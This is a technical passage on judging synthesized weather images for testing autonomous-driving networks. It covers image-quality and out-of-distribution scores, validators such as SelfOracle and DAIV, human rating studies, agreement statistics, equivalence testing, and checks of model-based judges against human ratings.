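Counting the spheres also reduces the effect of unusual photographs in the reference set. Precision, an older score, gives a synthesized image full credit for lying in any sphere. A real photograph taken through a wet lens, for example, lies far from the others and so has a huge sphere, and precision counts every poor image inside it as good. With *k* = 5, density gives an image that lies only in that sphere a fifth of a point.

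Both scores have a known expected value for a perfect generator, whose images follow the same distribution as the real ones. Naeem and colleagues proved that the expected density is exactly 1. For coverage, a real image's sphere contains no synthesized image only if the *k* images nearest to it, from both sets combined, are all real. With two sets of equal size, each of those neighbors is real about half the time, so the expected coverage is about $1 - 1/2^k$. Naeem and colleagues recommend *k* = 5 and 10,000 images per set, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969.

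The exact formula gives a target coverage of 0.973 for 50 images per set, so the target barely changes as the sets shrink, unlike the floor of FID. It does change if the sets differ in size. With 3,000 real photographs and 300 synthesized frames, even a perfect fog generator would reach a coverage of only 0.38.

In one trial, Naeem and colleagues started with ten clusters of data and gradually moved the synthesized samples into a single cluster. Coverage fell steadily, while recall, an older measure of variety, stayed high until that cluster held 90 percent of the samples. Density and coverage depend on the feature extractor, just as FID does. For generated digits that looked good, density was 0.047 with features from a network trained on ImageNet and 0.491 with features from an untrained network.

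Later work found other weaknesses in both scores. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) compared two identical bell-shaped distributions and found that density had a large bias and spread at 10,000 samples or fewer. Since the expected density is exactly 1 at any sample size, the bias may partly reflect scatter between runs. In another trial, the synthesized samples became steadily more varied, but coverage stayed at 1 and then dropped abruptly to 0. A sphere counts as covered if it contains even one synthesized image, so a set with little variety can cover every sphere if the spheres are large. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows very large. A tester can check for these problems by computing both scores between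 two halves of the real photographs, as for the FID floor.

### Three scores for a single image

Density and coverage require real photographs of the weather in question, while OOD scores require only the training images of the network under test. A team that trained its own network already has those images.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. An autoencoder trained on clear roads learns to rebuild clear roads, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. Most validators use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns each image into a bell-shaped distribution over codes instead of a single code. The error is the mean squared difference between the image *x* and its reconstruction *x′*, over width *W*, height *H* and *C* color channels:

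$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c} (x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc})^2$$

Likelihood is the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image. Training raises the density of the training images, so unfamiliar images should have a low density. Researchers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

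Mahalanobis distance works on features. It uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images' features, the same quantities that enter FID, and measures how far the features *f* of one image lie from the mean:

$$D = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ expresses the distance in units of the usual spread. Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 10 in the training images, edge sharpness has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A frame that differs from the mean by 5 only in brightness is then at distance 0.5, while one that differs by 5 only in sharpness is at distance 5. Kimin Lee and colleagues applied the distance to OOD detection in neural networks in 2018, with a separate mean for each category of object. Steering has no categories, so the distance must be measured from a single mean. The inverse exists only if the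 training set has more images than features, which is another reason to use few features with a small set.

### SelfOracle: choosing a false-alarm rate

A score becomes a validator once someone picks a threshold. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle to warn a moving car that its steering network is about to fail. The same procedure can filter synthesized images:

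1. Record frames in normal driving conditions and train a VAE on them.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of every frame.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to the errors. This is a skewed curve for positive quantities, and it suits sums of squared pixel errors if the pixel errors themselves are roughly bell-shaped.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and set the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it: $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, where *F* is the cumulative distribution.
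5. Reject any frame whose error exceeds θ. In a moving car, SelfOracle first averages the errors of the last few frames, so that a single odd frame does not set off the alarm.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the validator rejects about 100 of 10,000 normal frames. In the published example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15, which puts the threshold at about 1.7 times the mean error for a 1 percent rate and about 1.5 times for a 5 percent rate. The false-alarm rate covers only normal frames, so it does not measure how many broken images will pass.

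Stocco and Calzana tested the method in Udacity's driving simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. They added rain, snow, fog and nightfall, and divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. In normal conditions, the VAE version raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of windows when they set the target rate to 5 percent, and in 0.2 percent when they set it to 1 percent. The Gamma curve therefore fitted well at 5 percent, but the threshold it gave at 1 percent was too high.

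In the added weather, at the 5 percent setting, SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 crashes and departures from the road, or 77 percent. It also raised alarms in 1,027 windows that led to neither, so 72 percent of its alarms in bad weather were false, and a high reconstruction error was only a weak sign that a network would fail. DeepRoad's check, which Stocco and Calzana rebuilt because its code was not public, predicted 33 percent of the failures at the same setting.

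### DAIV: choosing a set of bad examples

SelfOracle sets its threshold without seeing a bad image. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used examples of foreign images instead. Their validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV, was built for image classifiers and works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the training images of the network under test. Its decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel.
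2. Score an image by its probability density under those means and variances, called the reconstruction probability. Familiar images score high.
3. Choose an anomalous set of images with the same dimensions as the normal ones but no categories in common. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as anomalies for handwritten digits, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 as anomalies for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.
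4. Score both sets, try a range of thresholds, and keep the one with the highest F-measure.
5. Reject every synthesized image that scores below the threshold.

The F-measure is $2PR/(P+R)$, where *P* is the share of rejected images that are anomalous and *R* is the share of anomalous images that the validator rejects. It is high only if both shares are high. For house numbers, the best threshold rejected 2.4 percent of the real images and accepted 6.2 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

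This threshold can depend heavily on the choice of anomalous set. Suppose five normal driving frames have reconstruction errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where higher is worse. An engineer uses five photographs of rooms as anomalies, with errors from 9 to 13. Any threshold between 5 and 9 separates the two sets perfectly, and the engineer picks 7. A colleague instead uses five badly made fog frames, with errors of 4.5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The best threshold is now between 4 and 4.5, which catches all five bad frames but also rejects one normal frame, for an F-measure of 0.91. A threshold between 5 and 6 would accept every normal frame but miss one bad frame, for an F-measure of 0.89. A well-made rain frame with an error of 6 would therefore pass the engineer's validator but fail the colleague's.

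Riccio and Tonella found such a difference when they applied both validators to the same 100 altered images of house numbers, using very similar VAEs and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent for SelfOracle. SelfOracle accepted 99 percent of the images and DAIV accepted 51 percent. Riccio and Tonella explain that DAIV placed about half of the images closer to CIFAR-10 than to the house numbers, although nearly all had reconstruction errors within the normal range.

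The choice of generative model also matters. Dola and colleagues repeated their study with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. The VAE and PixelCNN++ both told digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99. They then scored digits that a test generator, DLFuzz, had altered slightly to fool four classifiers. The VAE rejected 36 to 46 percent of the digits made for three of the classifiers and under 1 percent of those made for the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. A validator that reliably rejects clothing may therefore still accept slightly altered digits, and one that rejects photographs of rooms may still accept badly synthesized fog. A driving team that wants to use DAIV should build its anomalous set from flawed images its own generator produces, such as those with smeared lane markings or hard edges in the sky.

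Thresholds also don't carry over well from one dataset to another, as Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. A new camera or a new region probably calls for a new threshold. A very varied training set creates a different problem. When Riccio and Tonella trained the VAEs on ImageNet, both validators accepted every synthesized image, including incoherent patchworks that people did not recognize as real objects. The VAEs had learned so many small visual features that they could rebuild almost anything. One trained on footage from many cities and seasons might become just as permissive. (Across all the datasets, the validators agreed with human judges on 78 percent of images.)

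### Why likelihood can favor a blank image

Likelihood looks like the most principled of the three scores, but it has a well-known failure. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. They then scored images from several sources:

| Images scored by Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension (lower = more likely) |
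|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| Images of one constant color | 0.59 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. The gap in log-likelihood between the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test images was about 3,300 bits per image, summed over 3,072 pixel values. VAEs and PixelCNN failed in the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

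One explanation splits the average log-likelihood of a set of images into two parts. If *q* is the distribution of the images and *p* is the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, grows as the images depart from what the model has learned, which lowers their likelihood as intended. The entropy *H* measures how varied and unpredictable the images are. Simple images have low entropy, which raises their likelihood and can outweigh the effect of a larger divergence. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution.

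They also moved the pixels of ordinary images toward mid-gray, which raised the likelihood. Fog does much the same thing. If it mixes every pixel half and half with gray, it halves the contrast and cuts the variance of the pixels to a quarter. A foggy frame would therefore probably get a higher likelihood than the clear frames on which the network trained, and dense fog with no visible road would get a higher one still. Reconstruction error may have a similar weakness, since a flat gray picture contains little detail for a decoder to get wrong. Dola and colleagues knew of the failure and picked training sets on which it does not occur, but a driving team has to work with the footage it has.

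*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the main repairs that researchers have proposed:

- Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second one that captures mainly background statistics.
- Complexity corrections adjust the score for how simple the image is, for example by how well it compresses.
- Typicality tests reject likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low.
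- Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood rises when a VAE is adjusted to fit that one image.
- The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) lowers the score of images on which several trained models disagree.

A typicality test would reject the blank gray frame, but it might also reject a good photograph of fog, whose likelihood is unusually high for the same reason.

*Resultant* (2024) calls the cause of the failure unresolved and notes that image complexity cannot explain cases where the familiar and foreign images are equally complex. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models detect foreign images at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better, so learning the training distribution more closely does not by itself improve detection.

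Out-of-distribution research on driving mostly concerns unknown objects, not weather. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), one common benchmark, Lost and Found, contains small obstacles on the road, and another, Fishyscapes, inserts foreign objects into Cityscapes photographs. A detector that finds a stray object in one corner of a frame may not recognize a change that affects the whole frame.

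In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Knoll and Rottmann (2025) address both kinds of change. They pass the training images through a large pretrained vision network, fit a density model to the features, and score each new frame by the density of its features under that model. They consider the method promising for monitoring a car's camera. Using features should also make a blank frame less likely to get a high density score just because its contrast is low, although a tester would want to confirm this with gray frames before relying on it.

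### New weather or a broken image

An engineer adds fog to a clear frame precisely because the training data has little fog in it. A high OOD score may therefore mean that the fog is convincing and new to the network, or that the filter has ruined the picture. For a network trained on clear roads, four synthesized frames might turn out like this:

| Frame | Likely OOD score | Useful test? |
|---|---|---|
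| Clear road, slightly brighter | Low | Yes, but an easy one |
| Convincing fog | High | Yes |
| Fog with a hard bright edge across the sky | High | No |
| Flat gray with no road visible | Possibly low | No |

No single threshold separates the useful frames from the useless ones. DeepRoad's check, for example, rejected every real photograph of rain at one setting.

Ghobari and colleagues give an example from industry. A company that inspects power lines wanted to know how well its network would perform in Canadian snow, so it added snow to a photograph from South Korea. In one version the snow looked reasonable. In another a white-out hid the equipment, and in a third large snowflakes floated nonsensically across the picture. Only the first was valid, but a VAE trained on snow-free photographs could easily give all three a high error.

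Dola and colleagues reject images that a VAE scores as unlike its training data, whereas *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the same kind of score, reconstruction error, to find hard driving conditions. The study dropped conditions that would change the correct driving action, which left 52. It generated 2,000 images for each condition, ranked the conditions by their VAE reconstruction error, and divided them into in-distribution, in-between and out-of-distribution groups. It kept the high-error conditions in the test as the ones furthest from the training data.

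A large Mahalanobis distance can also be desirable when an image is meant to test a system. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, use the distance as one measure of how challenging an altered image is for an image search system. Weather simulation was among the techniques with the highest uncertainty scores and failure rates, but its images still looked fairly realistic. They scored realism separately, using a model that takes both images and text as input, because the uncertainty scores could not distinguish hard images from broken ones.

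The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. Kang, Feldt and Yoo argue in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) that tests are useful only if the inputs are realistic, and they search for test images among those that a VAE trained on real images can produce. In 2019, Feldt and Yoo had worked with Jinhan Kim on "surprise adequacy", a criterion under which test inputs should span many levels of surprise, including some outside the training distribution. Test inputs can be both realistic and surprising, but a VAE trained only on clear roads can hardly provide both, because it will rarely produce convincing fog.

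Dola and colleagues reject unfamiliar images because nobody can guarantee that a network will be accurate far from its training data. They outline a system in which an OOD detector checks each input first and returns an error for unfamiliar ones. Engineers would test the network only on familiar inputs, and test the detector on a wider range. In a car with such a detector, a convincing fog frame with a high OOD score tests the detector, which should hand control to the driver or stop the car. In a car without one, the network has to steer through the fog, and a failure on that frame is a fault in the network. The tester therefore needs to know whether the car has a detector before discarding the frame.

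Scoring each frame against two sets of images removes much of the conflict. Distance from the network's training images shows how new the frame is, and distance from real photographs of fog shows how plausible it is. A team with several thousand fog photographs could train a second VAE on most of them and set its threshold so that 1 percent of the rest fail. After checking that blank gray frames don't also pass, the team would keep the frames that pass the fog threshold but are far from the clear training images. Density can be used in a similar way if the reference set consists of real fog photographs. With only a few dozen fog photographs, as is common for rare weather, the team can't fit a reliable threshold and will need people to look at the frames.

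## Collecting human ratings of realism and validity

When a team has too few photographs of real fog to set a threshold, people have to judge the synthesized frames. In a rating study, several people assess a sample of frames, and the tester turns their answers into numbers. The images, the raters and the wording of the question all affect the result, so the tester should choose all three before rating begins.

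### Ask one question at a time

Realism, validity and label preservation each need a question of their own, and so does physical plausibility. A study of synthesized fog might ask:

- Realism: "How much does this image look like a photograph taken by a car's camera?"
- Physical plausibility: "Could this scene occur on a real road?"
- Validity: "Which way should the car steer, and how sure are you?"
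- Label preservation: "Do these two images show the same road, vehicles and people?"

A beautifully rendered truck that hovers a meter above the road should score high on realism and low on plausibility.

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, combined several of these questions into one. Their program, AutoMT, turns traffic rules into metamorphic tests. It edits a real driving frame, for example by adding a pedestrian or snow, and generates a short video from the result. Fifteen licensed drivers saw 118 pairs of source and altered videos and rated how realistic the altered one was, considering factors such as visual quality and consistency with the original. The mean rating was 3.61 out of 5, and 64.5 percent of the cases scored above neutral. In comments on three low-rated videos, one complaint was that trees had disappeared, another that pedestrians rarely appear in such a place,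 and the third that the picture looked blurry and too smooth. The mean rating combines these different ideas of realism, so an engineer can't tell from it what to repair.

In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to insert rare objects, such as a deer or a fallen ladder, into 29 driving scenes. Five raters scored 250 of these images separately for realism and plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean scores were 4.31 for realism and 4.47 for plausibility. In *WorldLens*, a benchmark for generated driving videos, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had raters score six qualities from 1 to 10: the realism of the whole scene, of the vehicles and of the pedestrians, physical plausibility, geometric consistency, and the safety of the traffic's behavior. Every extra question takes time, so a small team should probably ask only two or three.

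To assess validity, it is better to ask people to label an image than to ask them whether it has a label. Tang and colleagues had three annotators independently list every acceptable driving action for 1,768 images, such as "slow down, keep lane". The three lists were identical for 78.5 percent of the images. Annotators disagreed on 36 percent of the images with road hazards such as potholes and oil spills, but on only 16 percent of those with harmless objects such as plastic bags. Tang and colleagues attributed the difference to real ambiguity about whether to stay in lane, steer around the hazard or stop. They settled the disagreements by discussion. Someone testing a steering network could instead exclude frames on which competent drivers give very different answers, because it is hard to fault the network for failing on them.

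Raters can also check the metamorphic rule. In the AutoMT study, Liang and colleagues asked the same drivers whether each network's speed or steering was reasonable. The drivers agreed with about two thirds of the violations that the rule had flagged. In one disputed case, the program had added snow and the network broke the rule by keeping its speed, but drivers thought the road was safe enough.

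### Choose a format

| Format | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a single image, 1 to 5 | How good each image looks | Raters use the scale differently |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two images looks better | Both images may be poor |
| Real-or-synthetic judgment under a time limit | Whether people can tell the difference | The result depends on the time allowed |

Single ratings give every frame its own score, so they suit a team that wants to find the bad frames. Labeling the points of the scale in words helps raters use it consistently, since one person's 3 may otherwise be another's 4.

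Side-by-side choices avoid the problem of personal scales and are more sensitive to small differences. *ReactDrive* (2026) used them to compare a new generator of driving videos with five older ones. Each of 34 raters received 20 randomly chosen pairs, each with a ReactDrive video and an older model's video of the same case. The raters didn't know which model had made which video, and the left and right positions were random. They completed 623 of 680 comparisons and gave four separate judgments on each, one of them on visual quality. A tester who compares synthesized fog with real fog in this way should pair frames of the same or very similar roads, because otherwise raters may choose the nicer street. A study can also combine individual scores with side-by-side choices. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) had reviewers score images of road work zones one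 by one and then choose between the two images in each pair.

In a real-or-synthetic test, half of the images are photographs and the rater has to say which are. A study should report the answers for the two halves separately. A rater who calls 70 of 100 synthesized frames synthetic, and also 50 of 100 photographs, can tell the difference to some extent. A second rater who says "synthetic" to 90 of 100 images in each half catches more of the synthesized frames but can't tell them from photographs.

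The time limit should depend on the purpose of the study. A few seconds are enough for a first impression, while a longer look lets raters search for warped lane markings or repeated textures. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested LanEvil++, a set of images from the CARLA simulator with shadows, reflections and tire marks that resemble lane lines. Participants saw each image for 3 seconds and then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. The session covered 300 images in 30 minutes, or 6 seconds per image including the rating. Such a study can show that an image looks natural at first glance, but it would miss many small faults.

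### Add real images and hide which is which

A rating of 4.3 is hard to interpret unless raters also score real photographs in the same session, because real images do not get perfect scores. Tang and colleagues included 75 photographs of naturally occurring rare situations, which averaged 4.58 for realism and 4.63 for plausibility. In the LanEvil++ study, real images averaged 3.98. The simulated LanEvil++ images averaged 3.89, well below the 4.31 of CoLT-Drive but closer to the score of the real images in their own study.

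The controls need as much care as a reference set for FID, since they should differ from the synthesized images only in being real. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) applied this idea to behavior instead of appearance. Its raters saw three videos of each scenario: one with the simulator's default controller, one with the new method, and one with trajectories taken from real traffic. Some deliberately broken frames, such as fog with a hard edge across the sky, are also useful. If raters score these as high as the photographs, the study can't detect bad fog.

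Raters should see the images in shuffled order, without file names or other clues to their origin. They should judge realism before label preservation, because a rater who has seen the clear source frame knows that the foggy one is altered. Repeated scenes can also reveal which images are synthetic. In CoLT-Drive, the real controls never repeated a scene, while the 250 synthetic images came from only 29 scenes, so a rater who noticed this could have guessed that a familiar street meant a synthetic image.

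Repeated scenes also reduce the amount of information in a sample. If a street looks slightly odd in one version, it probably looks odd in all of them. For *n* images with *m* from each scene, and a correlation ρ between the ratings of two images from one scene, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 10 images per scene and ρ = 0.2, 250 images are equivalent to 250/2.8, or about 89, independent images. Tang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenes to compute confidence intervals. A tester can do the same by drawing scenes at random with replacement, keeping all the images of each chosen scene, recomputing the mean, and repeating this a few thousand times. As with FID, frames from one drive should stay together.

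A rating study should report how its images were selected. The 118 AutoMT pairs came only from cases that passed an automated check, which rejected more than half of the program's output. CoLT-Drive regenerated failed images and put the rest through six rounds of human review. The ratings in both studies therefore apply to filtered images, and a team that skips the filter should expect lower scores.

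### Choose and check the raters

Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity requires human experts. For images used to test a steering network, licensed drivers are probably expert enough, preferably drivers who have experienced the weather shown. Raters need local knowledge to answer questions about signs and rules. In another part of the AutoMT study, three specialists in metamorphic testing checked whether the program had interpreted the traffic rules correctly. Their agreement was almost perfect for California (a kappa of 0.94) but only moderate for Germany (0.42). Liang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar signs and ambiguous translations explain the lower figure.

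Online raters can be careless, so a study needs a way to catch random clicking. In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a program that puts an image into words, has a language model change a detail such as the weather, and generates a new image that follows the edges of the old one. To judge the images, they recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 50 tasks with an approval rate above 95 percent, and they added control questions to filter out unreliable answers. Five workers judged each image, and a question counted only if at least four of them agreed.

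For driving, the workers looked at 100 altered frames from the simulated dataset SHIFT and judged whether the alterations had preserved the road, pedestrians and vehicles. Baresi and colleagues left out the questions without a consensus. The last column below counts those questions as failures.

| Content | Questions | No consensus | Preserved, without those | Preserved, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
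| Road | 100 | 7 | 98.9% | 92% |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 2 | 84.6% | 73% |
| Vehicles | 25 | 1 | 100% | 96% |

The last column is the better guide to validity, because an image has no clear label if five people can't agree whether it still contains a pedestrian. The pedestrian figure is very uncertain, since 11 of 13 images is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 96 percent. This affects the test results, because the segmenter that Baresi and colleagues tested made many more errors on pedestrians in the altered frames, and some of those pedestrians may no longer have been there.

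A study should also draw a separate sample from the images that make a network fail, because these are more likely than average to be invalid. When Baresi and colleagues altered ordinary photographs, all but one of 300 randomly chosen images kept their label. Among images that a classifier had got wrong, workers considered only 82.7 percent valid. Baresi and colleagues then reduced their average failure rate from 47.0 to 38.9 percent to allow for the invalid images.

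Researchers should decide the rules for excluding raters before looking at the results. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* kept 44 participants and dropped seven "non-discriminative evaluators" for inattention or biased rating. Someone who gives every video the same score may be careless, but may also be right that the videos look equally real. It is safer to exclude people who fail obvious checks, for example by rating a scrambled frame as realistic.

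Comments help explain low scores, but asking for them can distort the scores. The AutoMT drivers had to give a reason only for ratings below neutral, so a driver in a hurry could save time by choosing "neutral". Asking for a reason on a random share of all ratings removes this incentive.

### Measure agreement

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but partly reflects luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

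$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two drivers judge whether 100 fog frames are valid:

| | Driver B: valid | Driver B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A: valid | 90 | 5 |
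| Driver A: invalid | 5 | 0 |

The two drivers agree on 90 of the 100 frames, but each rates 95 percent of them valid. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If the drivers had agreed on 45 valid and 45 invalid frames and split on the other 10, agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80.

The low kappa in the first case is useful because it reflects the fact that the drivers never agree on which frames are invalid. Both drivers rate 95 percent of the frames as valid, which is enough if the tester only wants to know roughly what share is valid, but their ratings are useless for removing the bad frames. A study should therefore report the percentage agreement and the full table of answers next to kappa.

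On a 5-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

The sums run over all pairs of answers *i* and *j*. The observed share of each pair is $o_{ij}$, the share expected by chance is $e_{ij}$, and the penalty $w_{ij}$ is usually $|i-j|$ or $(i-j)^2$. With the squared penalty, a disagreement of 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as one of 4 against 5. The choice of penalty can change the result considerably, so the report should state which one was used. Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters.

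Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing ratings, and categories, ranks or numbers. In the two-driver example, alpha is also about −0.05. Tang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.78 for realism and 0.82 for plausibility. These values are high for ratings clustered around 4 and 5, where raters often agree by chance.

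The AutoMT ratings had a weighted Fleiss' kappa of only 0.27. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later asked 30 drivers a narrower question, whether the surrounding vehicles in 12 simulator videos followed realistic paths, and got a kappa of 0.714. The clearer question probably helped, but kappa also depends on how much the videos differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't prove that it did.

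The average of many ratings can be reliable even when kappa is low. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the mean of *k* raters is $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With *r* = 0.27 and 15 raters, this is 0.85, so another group of 15 drivers would rank the videos in much the same order. (This treats kappa as a reliability, which is roughly correct for squared penalties, and assumes that all 15 drivers rated every video.) If the question is unclear, however, the average will be a stable mixture of several meanings of "realistic". An intraclass correlation, another common measure of agreement, can refer to one rater or to the mean of all of them, so it matters which version a study reports. The vehicle-pedestrian study used the version for the mean, which rises with the number of raters.

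*Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* reports the average difference, in points, between two reviewers' scores for the same image on a scale from 1 to 5. This measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, but it is easy to interpret.

### Test for equivalence

In the LanEvil++ study, Zhang and colleagues had 100 participants from a university campus rate 150 simulated and 150 real images. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98, and the researchers concluded that the simulated images look comparatively natural. The gap of 0.09 points is small, but they report neither the spread of the ratings nor a statistical test, so readers cannot tell how large the true gap might be. An ordinary significance test would not settle this either, because it only checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, and a study with few images or noisy raters will often fail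 to rule that out even if the true gap is large.

An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out a gap that matters:

1. Before collecting ratings, choose a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, such as 0.2 points.
2. Average the ratings of each image, and subtract the mean for synthesized images from the mean for real ones.
3. Compute a 90 percent confidence interval for this difference, resampling by scene if scenes repeat.
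4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests (TOST) at the 5 percent level, one against each end of the margin.

Suppose the image averages in the LanEvil++ study had a standard deviation of 0.7 and all the images were independent. The standard error of the difference would be 0.7 × √(2/150), or about 0.08, and the 90 percent interval would run from −0.04 to 0.22. The gap would not be statistically significant, but the images would also fail the equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, so the study would be too small to show either a difference or equivalence.

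In CoLT-Drive, by contrast, synthetic images scored 4.31 for realism (interval 4.24 to 4.38) and real ones scored 4.58 (4.50 to 4.66), so the gap of 0.27 is clearly not zero. Tang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the two look equally real. If these are 95 percent intervals, a 90 percent interval for the gap runs from about 0.18 to 0.36. The images would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 and fail one with a margin of 0.2.

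The result depends heavily on the margin, so the tester needs a reason for choosing it. The tester can have people rate fog frames with a fault just serious enough to make a test unusable, then set the margin well below the resulting drop in scores. The tester could also base the margin on the gap in scores between real photographs from two cameras, since a gap of that size is normal among real images.

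The margin also determines how many images the study needs. With a standard deviation of 0.7, a margin of 0.2 and no true gap, the study needs about 210 independent images of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of passing. If the true gap is 0.1, it needs about 600. Extra raters reduce the noise in each image's score, but they can't make up for a small number of scenes.

Two sets of images can have the same average rating even if one contains a few terrible frames, and the same is true of FID. Tang and colleagues also counted the images with a median rating of at least 4 on both questions and found 228 of 250. A tester should look more closely at the other 22.

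Similar ratings also don't mean that a network will treat the images alike. Zhang and colleagues tested lane detectors trained only on real photographs. The detectors' F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false lanes, were 77 to 97 percent on real test images and 48 to 58 percent on LanEvil++. The misleading shadows and reflections account for some of that drop, but 3-second ratings can't measure how much.

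### Check a model judge against people

Human ratings are slow, so some researchers ask a model that takes both images and text as input to do the rating. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCtrl*, use such a judge for their Driving Video Realism Score (DVRS), which compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones:

1. A model writes a checklist of things that should be true of city driving videos, covering traffic behavior, physics and social conventions. The same list serves for every comparison.
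2. For each clip, the judge reports the percentage of items that the clip satisfies. It also scores visual realism out of 100, and physical plausibility, cause and effect, and consistency over time out of 10 each.
3. The program averages each score over the generated clips and over the real clips, and takes the absolute difference.
4. It averages the three differences for plausibility, cause and effect, and consistency, and multiplies the result by 10 to match the other scales.
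5. DVRS is the mean of this number and the differences for the checklist and visual realism. Lower is better.

DriveCtrl's Cityscapes-style videos scored 3.55 on the checklist, 14.4 on motion and events, and 13.93 on visual realism, which gives a DVRS of 10.63. The older generators scored between 13.42 and 60.40.

Zhao and colleagues checked the score by comparing real videos with other real videos from the same dataset. DVRS was 0.99 for Cityscapes and 3.34 for Waymo. These low values show that the score is stable across different real clips, but a judge that gave every clip the same mark would score a perfect 0. The large differences between generators show that the judge's marks depend on something in the videos. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the judge with human raters, so it is untested whether people would respond to the same things.

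Zhang and colleagues also had two driving models that process images and text rate the LanEvil++ images. The models gave the simulated images an average of 4.23 and the real ones 4.32. Human ratings showed the same 0.09-point gap, but the models and the people could still have disagreed about every image.

A judge is better grounded when it is trained on human scores. For WorldLens, Liang and colleagues collected human scores and written reasons for about 26,000 videos and trained a judge to produce both. They report that it also works well on videos from generators that were not in its training data.

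*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) offers a useful way to check a judge, although its judge scored written answers about traffic situations, not images. Three researchers scored the same answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had written each answer. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the researchers' average and differed from it by 1.22 points on average. An error of that size may be tolerable for separating good images from terrible ones, but it is too large for deciding whether one frame is slightly less realistic than another. Averaging over many frames reduces random error but not a constant bias.

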